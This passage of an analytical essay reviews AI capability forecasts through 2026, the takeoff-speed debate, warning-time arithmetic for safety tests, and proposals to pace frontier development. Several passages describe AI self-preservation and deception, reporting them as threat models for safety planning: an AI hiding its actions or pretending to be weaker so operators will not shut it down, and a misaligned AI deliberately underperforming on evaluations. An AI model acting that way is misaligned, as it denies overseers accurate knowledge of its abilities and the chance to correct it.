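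On Cybench, a hacking test, some forecasters failed to extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, so their forecasts were about what companies would publish as well as what models could do.

The revenue forecasts were further off. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on old numbers for OpenAI, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast therefore implied growth of about 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct starting figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly half the error on a log scale. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew 4.8 times that year, while many forecasters were extending a trend of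 two to three times.

People who expected very fast progress also made mistakes, but by overestimating it. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over all coding work and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of its pace. At that pace, 12 months of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

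AI 2027's largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and the best score was 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the forecasters' model implied. The forecast should be scored on the published curve, because readers had no other record of what the forecasters expected.

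### Forecasts that extended the slower trend

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest forecasters had predicted 40% by the end of 2025, so the result that surprised Todd was almost exactly what they expected.

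Todd gives two reasons for his error. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast rate and the slow one. The fast rate held. He also misjudged how scores grow. On a benchmark's S-shaped curve, steady gains in capability add equal amounts to the log odds of the score *s*:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, nearly as much as the 0.81 added by a rise from 10% to 20%, while a rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will treat the rise from 2% to 4% as trivial and then fail to anticipate the steep part of the curve.

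Even on a log-odds scale, whether a result is on trend depends on where the trend starts. A straight line from a FrontierMath score of 2% just before o3 to 40% a year later reaches roughly 90% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But o3 scored nearly 19% in Epoch AI's own tests, and a line that starts there reaches only about 60%, which puts the actual score far ahead of the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a broader sample through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers April and May 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster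 expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel's medians may have come from extending METR's older growth rate. The survey opened on April 20, which left 255 days in the year. If the 80% horizon doubled every 207 days, the long-run rate that METR first reported for the 50% horizon, it would grow from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 by the end of the year. If it doubled every 131 days, the more recent rate, it would reach about 5.8 hours. The panel's medians match the first result, and Todd's forecast of 6 hours is close to the second. METR had published the faster estimate in January, so a forecaster in April could have used it.

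The experts' longer forecast implies an even slower rate. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so the two medians together imply one doubling about every three years after 2026. The medians answer separate questions, so any single expert may not have held this view. Anyone who did was predicting an abrupt slowdown and would need a separate argument for it.

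LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, were even further off. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the experts' median forecasts from late 2025 as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, says the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

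Some of that apparent four-year leap is noise. According to a comment on the institute's report, the test had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. One extra solution raises the score by almost seven percentage points, and luck can only raise the answer because the question resolves on the best result.

Experts and superforecasters have tended to make similar errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast long-term risks and related trends. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on 38 questions and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

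### Whether the trend changed again

A later miss is harder to classify. On January 14, 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by year's end. She set her median at 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. At a steady doubling rate, her median forecast would have reached that level around July.

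By early March, Cotra had raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 12-hour estimate is weak evidence that the trend had changed, because its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is anywhere from hardly any progress to nearly four doublings over the earlier record. The results on individual tasks are more persuasive. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

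Cotra's forecast may never be clearly proved right or wrong, because most of her January range lies above 16 hours, where METR's measurements become unreliable. She could be right about AI agents even if METR can no longer reliably measure the number she forecast.

*METR Time Horizons* reasonably predicted that growth would slow back down in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly. But METR's study of Anthropic suggests that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

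If that is right, forecasts from the summer of 2025 missed because forecasters gave too little weight to a trend already under way, and because the trend then sped up again. Outsiders can't check the later acceleration well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Google found no significant acceleration in its own research, so it is also unclear how widely the change applies.

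### Mathematics as the hardest case

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

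Almost nobody had expected this so soon:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of about this rank | Median around 2054 |
| Prediction market, July 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | 31% |
| 277 LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves one or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
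| Todd | AI solves one | 7% by December 2027 |
| 17 Metaculus forecasters, June 2026 | AI working independently solves one, with publication in a peer-reviewed journal | 26.5% before 2030 |

Todd reports the 2024 survey and his own estimate. The other figures come from *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) and Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024).

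Measured in bits, the surprise is smaller than the 28-year gap between a median of 2054 and the result suggests. Suppose a researcher with that median thought a solution equally likely in each year, given that none had come before. She would have put the chance of one by late 2026 at a little over 4%, so its arrival would carry about 4.5 bits of surprise, compared with 3.8 bits for Todd's 7%.

The low figures for 2027 can also be easy to misread, because of how LEAP defined "solved". In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, who gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Mayland noticed that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognizes a solution, so a solution had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. His 2% was mostly a forecast about that rule, and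 the proofs of 2026 don't refute it. The experts' 10% was if anything too high for the question they answered, although it sounds like an underestimate of AI.

The forecasts for 2030 are a better guide to what people thought AI could do, because a proof published by the end of 2028 could still satisfy the two-year rule. The median expert gave only a 20% chance for 2030. Doubts about AI only partly explain this low figure. In November 2025, the Metaculus forecasters quoted on isinlor's (2020) question page, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, gave only a 25% chance that anyone, human or machine, would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem by October 2028.

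**Did any capability trend point to 2026?** FrontierMath showed AI improving very quickly at hard mathematics, but its problems have known answers, so even a score of 100% would not amount to solving a problem that has defeated mathematicians for a century. One expert on the LEAP panel argued that AI could apply known techniques but could not do this sort of creative work at all. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insight.

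Extrapolating the time-horizon trend would not have given 2026 either. Assume the Riemann hypothesis is a task of ten person-years, at 2,000 working hours a year. If the 50% horizon started at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every 131 days, it would reach that length in late 2029. If the task takes a thousand person-years, the date is 2032. Both dates are much closer to 2026 than 2054 is, but they are still years too late.

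One reason is that a time horizon measures reliability, while finding a proof takes only one successful attempt. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each independent attempt, a thousand attempts give it about a 63% chance of at least one success, and a computer can discard the failures. A benchmark that reports average success would score the same system at about 0.1%.

Forecasters therefore missed the event mainly because the available metrics were poorly linked to it. Whether it was also a discontinuity has no good answer. AI had solved no Millennium problems in any earlier year, so the past rate is zero and AI Impacts' formula fails. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026. A record of the open problems AI had solved, graded by difficulty, might have shown a steady climb, but forecasters in 2025 had no such record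 to extend.

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, and gave a timeframe of a year to a year and a half. Later reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. The solution came about two months after that timeframe ended, which counts as on time under the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used. Under the standards for credit, this is a dated prediction because he gave no probability. He was also talking about his own company's project, whereas the solution came from OpenAI.

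Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". This public ridicule shows that the prediction was not obvious, but it cannot replace a probability estimate.

The best full forecasts came from the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts, who gave AI at least an even chance of the achievement by 2030. These experts stated an event, a deadline and a probability, and they answered many other questions that can also be scored. They did not foresee 2026, but this substantial minority thought the achievement likely within about five years, much earlier than 2054.

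Hassabis's statement was the largest influence on Mayland's forecast of 40% for 2030, which was twice the panel's median. As with the leaks before o1, news of one company's work influenced a forecaster more than any trend line did. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had noted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Todd now thinks those leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

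### Benchmark tasks and real work

The mathematical results came sooner than the metrics suggested. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that for ordinary work, the metrics overstate progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) starts from an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, 2026. Naam estimates that this is 133 times the horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon for those inside Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

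The 26.7 hours comes from converting ECI scores into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, and it describes the leading models of the day. When Naam matches the models to those the companies used, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which is still a very large gap.

OpenAI's documents allow a rough check. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes agents that succeed more often on long tasks than they did in January but still need steering. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the follow-up's success rates for work without any intervention. The first two rows below show those rates. The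 other two come from fitting METR's curve to them, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric mean, 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12 minutes and hardly grew in seven months, which supports his claim that progress has been much slower on real work than on benchmarks. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, in line with METR's benchmark trend. So Naam is right about the level and about reliability, but his case for slow growth depends on choosing the 80% standard. Each curve is based on only two numbers, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data.

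OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The success rate will understate the gain in capability if they give agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which tasks suit agents. Success also depended heavily on the type of task, with agents succeeding without help 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. A task doesn't count as unaided if a person gave the agent even a hint.

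For Google, Naam relies on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google found no research speed-up, which broadly fits his argument, but the pace of a company's research is different from the length of task an agent can finish.

Models' performance on benchmarks is closest to their performance at work when the task is fully specified. Import AI (2026) describes a test called MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI think the same task would take a person between two and 17 weeks. Most work inside a company comes with vaguer instructions and no automatic check on the result.

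METR has begun to measure how AI progress differs between work with checkable results and work that depends on judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates models on work relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Because the time-horizon line tracks work with checkable results, forecasters need separate evidence about work that depends on judgment.

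## Which question matters for takeoff and for warning time

A forecast that is a year off about when AI will reach a benchmark score usually does little harm, but a similar error about takeoff could leave governments and AI companies with no time to prepare.

### Precursors and their effects

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff is about continuity. As Alexander sums it up in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse but still impressive version a little earlier. If so, AI that changes the world a great deal will come before AI that transforms it, and people will notice the earlier changes.

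World output now takes about 25 years to double, so Christiano's test (a doubling over four years before the first doubling within one) requires an intermediate period in which growth averages about 19% a year instead of roughly 3%. A takeoff can pass this test and still be very fast. Suppose growth is 3% in the first year and the rate then doubles annually, to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%. Over the second to fifth years output grows by a factor of

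$$1.06 \times 1.12 \times 1.24 \times 1.48 \approx 2.18,$$

so it doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Christiano would call this slow, although the economy goes from ordinary growth to nearly doubling in a year in only five years. In the second year, growth of 6% could pass for a strong recovery from a recession.

Yudkowsky replies that a precursor with nearly all of a system's technology need not have nearly all of its effects. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Thresholds in the world can also turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, while an AI that can hide everything is free to act.

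He thinks deception, like slow regulation, could keep intermediate AI from showing up in economic output. An AI that expected people to shut it down if they knew its abilities might pretend to be weaker than it is. In either case, a graph of output would show ordinary growth followed by a sudden break, even if AI ability had risen smoothly.

Much of the dispute was about what the difference between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to writing, mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technology or science, so those abilities could stay undeveloped for a long time and then appear quickly. He argues that AI companies do select for usefulness and would not leave an easy tenfold improvement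 unused. Yudkowsky still thinks the human case shows that a small change in design can bring many skills at once. Alexander was persuaded that the analogy deserves little weight.

Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect smooth progress only in what developers are trying to improve, and he says that other features of a technology change abruptly all the time. This matters for safety because companies are trying hard to make AI better at programming and research, but not at deceiving the people who test it. His argument therefore offers little assurance that the ability to deceive testers would grow gradually.

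Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's position with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely. The year its IQ rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about an improvement on some benchmark, and the year its IQ rises from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. The growth rate is the same every year, so neither jump is a discontinuity in the exponential trend.

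At that rate, the rise from 15 to 66 takes

$$\frac{\ln(66/15)}{\ln 3} \approx 1.35 \text{ years,}$$

or about 16 months. Someone who had the right metric, and knew roughly which level would transform society, could use those months to prepare. Someone who had the metric but not the level would see a straight line and have no idea which part of it mattered.

Continuity affects how far apart successive systems are, and how far one developer can get ahead of its rivals. If a company makes five years of progress in one step, tests of its previous system reveal little about the new one, and its competitors are left five years behind. That company alone might then decide how the technology is used. If progress is gradual, Alexander expects governments and many companies to share that influence, and people to have a chance to experiment on AI slightly below human level.

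Even these distances depend on how fast capability grows. Suppose growth is smooth and a rival is three months behind. The rival has about 60% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every four months, but only an eighth if it doubles every month.

### When AI does the research

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a fast takeoff is that AI will eventually improve AI. He argues that historical growth rates reflect the speed of the minds that produced them. If chip designers thought a million times faster, a year and a half of thinking would take them 47 seconds, and it would be strange to expect chips to improve no faster per calendar year than before. Christiano accepts that this feedback could lead to runaway growth, but he expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration would build up gradually.

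Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR put at roughly twofold in November 2026, provides some evidence about this middle stage. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week investigation, which included interviews with roughly 15 employees. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

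A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in research effort. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and better methods. Let *c* be the growth that comes from compute and *s* the growth that comes from methods. If the total doubles while *c* stays the same, growth from methods has to rise by a factor of

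$$\frac{2(c+s)-c}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s}.$$

That factor is 3 if the two sources contributed equally at first, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much as compute. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and the compute is fixed, the researchers' work has to increase by the square of that factor, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra allows for 4 to 9 at the start of the acceleration, then raises her rough estimate for today to 10 because each further improvement is harder to find.

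Progress could be twice as fast in calendar time and still be on trend relative to research effort, as DeepMind's idea of approximate continuity allows. Cotra's tenfold figure can't be used to test that idea because she derived it from the acceleration. Anthropic staff informally report that AI speeds up their work about 12-fold. Their figure is separate from hers and close to it, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

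Outsiders also could not easily tell whether Anthropic had made one jump or started to progress faster. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about half a year of normal progress in two months, and raises the possibility that it marked a faster trend. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress afterwards. Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. A change in the rate matters more for takeoff than a single jump, and the evidence for it was inside the company.

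The acceleration surprised forecasters who had been describing its cause for years. On August 16, 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident in them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues called the new evidence "very unexpected" (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They calculate that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, so the result carried more than 4.6 bits of surprise.

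The same speedup was only five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario from April 2025. That scenario therefore came closer than the more careful model its authors were using in August 2026, although they had not offered the scenario as a median forecast. They had foreseen the kind of advance and its mechanism, but its size and date surprised them.

Other people's records are mixed. In May, METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate AI research. METR gave no probability for this, and Mowshowitz reports that its own team did not expect a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for one of its models.

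If the true speedup is nearer 1.3 than 2, most of these forecasters were less wrong than they now believe. Lifland and colleagues have nevertheless changed their forecasts substantially, and all of them now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will have AI systems that can replace the best human researchers. Patel (2026) records a wider range of opinion in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and the researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%.

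Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slows down. This is consistent with his argument for precursors, which was about the order in which systems arrive, not the dates.

### How much warning a signal gives

Warning time is the interval between a signal that decision-makers accept and the arrival of the capability it warns of. A common kind of signal is a model passing a test set well below the dangerous level. Suppose the dangerous level is *M* times the level of the test, capability doubles every *d* months, and decision-makers accept the result at once. The warning time is then

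$$W = d \log_2 M.$$

With a margin of 8 and a doubling time of four months, the warning time is 12 months. Four months is realistic for at least one metric. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports estimates of 4 and 4.5 months for the doubling time of METR's time horizon.

Decision-makers rarely accept a signal at once. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, it took 113 days, or 3.7 months, for an outside body to say so publicly. The last column below subtracts this delay.

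| What happens after the test | Calculation | Months if accepted at once | Months after a 3.7-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 4 × log₂ 8 | 12 | 8.3 |
| Immediate fourfold jump | 4 × log₂ (8/4) | 4 | 0.3 |
| Doubling time falls to 2 months | 2 × log₂ 8 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Both | 2 × log₂ (8/4) | 2 | None |

A fourfold jump uses up two doublings, which removes eight months of warning at the old rate, regardless of the margin. Halving the doubling time halves the remaining warning time. The jump is worse when the margin is 8. A margin of 64 gives 24 months of warning under steady progress, which the jump reduces to 16 months and the faster trend to 12. At a margin of 16, both reduce the warning time equally.

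The effect of a jump also depends on its timing: a fourfold jump during the last eight months crosses the dangerous level immediately, because less than a factor of four then remains to that level.

Forecasts can lengthen the warning in two ways. If decision-makers accept a forecast six months before the test result, preparations can start six months earlier. If planners foresee a fourfold jump, they can also set the test at a thirty-second of the dangerous level instead of an eighth. The jump is no smaller, but it then leaves a factor of 8 before the dangerous level, which restores the 12 months of warning.

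A correct forecast does not help if nobody acts on it. Mowshowitz complains that outsiders took very fast AI progress seriously only when METR reported it, though people inside AI companies had been warning about it loudly. Christiano worries that even clear signs may not be enough, because risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for anyone to notice problems and respond properly. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2021 about COVID-19. Its waves were fairly predictable locally, but rich countries still did not hurry to build more vaccine factories.

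### Extrapolation and its limits

Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on continuity more openly than most. Shah and colleagues argue that a jump straight from today's chatbots to AI that makes all human labour obsolete would almost certainly bring a major problem they had not foreseen. If capabilities instead grow fairly smoothly as inputs increase, developers can test their safety methods on each system and find mistaken assumptions as they go. They can also plan for the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale, and leave planning for far more powerful AI until later.

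This reasoning can still hold if some jumps occur, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. In the warning-time example, one eightfold jump would use up the whole margin, and so would two fourfold jumps in the same year. A jump in one narrow skill would leave tests of other skills as informative as before, but a general jump would move a model past many warning tests and many dangerous levels at once.

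Since the limits are relative to inputs, automated research could still leave "very little calendar time" for noticing problems and reacting. Shah and colleagues propose letting AI take on more of the safety work. They also want developers to schedule protections against misuse using forecasts of when models will reach each threshold. Their plan therefore uses the trend to decide what to test and a forecast to decide when the protections must be ready.

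Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, object to relying on tests for precursors. Doing so assumes that a weaker, measurable ability comes before each dangerous one, and that evaluators will detect it in time. The gap between the two may be smaller than expected, so a model could gain the dangerous ability between scheduled tests. For example, if the gap is a factor of 2 and the doubling time is two months, a developer that tests every three months could miss the precursor.

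More frequent testing would solve that problem, but it would not help if the two abilities appear together. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a single cause could produce both, such as a breakthrough in training or a better way of using an existing model. They cite a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software flaw. At first the model succeeded 5% of the time, but when other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, the same model succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt and every time when allowed several attempts. The developer had not trained a new model, so a test schedule tied to training would have missed the change.

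A failed test is also weak evidence that an ability is absent. Evaluators may not have found the right way to elicit it, and a misaligned AI might perform badly on purpose. Some risks could begin while a company is training a model or using it internally, before any test of the finished version. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show when people must act at the latest, but cannot guarantee that this will be early enough.

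These are good reasons to distrust a passing grade, but Barnett and Thiergart do not estimate how often a dangerous ability would arrive without a precursor. Shah and colleagues found few cases of a score jumping from chance to near-perfect, which suggests that such arrivals are uncommon. A few exceptions could still cause a catastrophe. The tests may also be losing some of their value, because Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

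### Proposals to slow the pace

Several AI company leaders proposed ways to gain time in late 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written by the head of Anthropic and published in September, argued that companies should slow capability growth so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under his proposal, companies could not use a model significantly more capable than its predecessors to help build stronger ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait.

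This rule's main strength is that it does not depend on a forecast. However fast AI becomes at research, evaluators would have two or three months to examine each new model before it could be used to help develop the next. Ninety days is about three-quarters of a doubling if the doubling time is four months, and about one and a half doublings if it falls to two months.

The rule depends on judging what counts as "significantly greater". A large jump would clearly trigger the wait, but a series of small improvements might never do so, although together they could take AI just as far. A rule designed around jumps can therefore be easiest to avoid when progress is smooth, unless it requires each model to be compared with a fixed starting point.

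*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) modelled the wait under the generous assumption that it started in January 2027 and covered every improvement. In the model, the wait delayed AI that could fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide distributions. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If that policy stayed in place throughout takeoff, the modelled delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively.

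Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the driver needs to stop, not just slow down. His scenario allows for six more generations of models after AI starts to improve itself. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because the company can keep doing research with its older models during each wait.

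In the warning-time formula, a wait helps mainly against a shrinking doubling time. It does little about a jump that happens during training, since the new model already has the ability when the wait begins. A wait would still help if the main danger came from what that model went on to build.

OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal on November 30. As The Next Web reported, they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to require adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words (strictly, tokens) that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

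$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss that researchers track during training, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity tends to improve smoothly with scale, so companies could forecast fairly well when they would reach a perplexity limit.

But a smooth measure is a useful limit only if it tracks the abilities people are worried about. Some exam scores stay at the level of guessing until loss falls to a certain point and then climb, so a small improvement in perplexity can accompany a large change in what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised other objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable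 and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The history of reasoning models supports Kaplan's worry. Much of o1's gain came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, neither of which aims to improve a model's prediction of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity could therefore have allowed one of the largest recent changes in AI progress. Adding task-based tests would cover more of what matters, but it would also bring back the abrupt changes in scores and the disputed thresholds that perplexity avoids.

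### What different decisions require

To judge whether its current safety tests will still work on its next model, a developer needs to know whether capability is rising smoothly or jumping, preferably measured against inputs. Whether anyone predicted the trend is irrelevant to that judgment. It is also irrelevant to how often the developer should test, which depends mostly on the current rate of progress.

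Anthropic's safety policy contains a rule of this type. According to Cotra, the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation plausibly explains the change. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. They need to agree on a baseline to settle this, but they don't need a forecast. The rate condition is roughly met at METR's central estimate, but not at the estimate of 1.4 that includes other companies' models.

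Governments and companies need a forecast for preparations that take longer than the likely warning time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement, because the United States is not that far ahead of China. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. They could not complete work on this scale after a signal that gives them 12 months or less of warning.

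A rough forecast can be enough to decide whether to prepare. If preparing costs a tenth of the harm it would prevent, it is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% would then both justify preparing, and they agree that society needs a plan in either case. A forecaster who gave 4% would decide not to prepare, so the large errors of 2026 could have changed the decision, even though many ordinary disagreements between forecasters would not.

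Choosing a safety margin requires both a trend and a forecast. Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare. At the current rate a margin of 8 is enough, but planners may expect the doubling time to fall to two months and also want to allow for a fourfold jump. They then need a margin of 256, since

$$2 \log_2\!\left(\frac{256}{4}\right) = 12.$$

A model at that stage would have only 1/256 of the dangerous capability. Its test results would be much weaker evidence of the danger than those of a model with 1/8 of the capability, so a government that acted on them would be relying mostly on the forecast.
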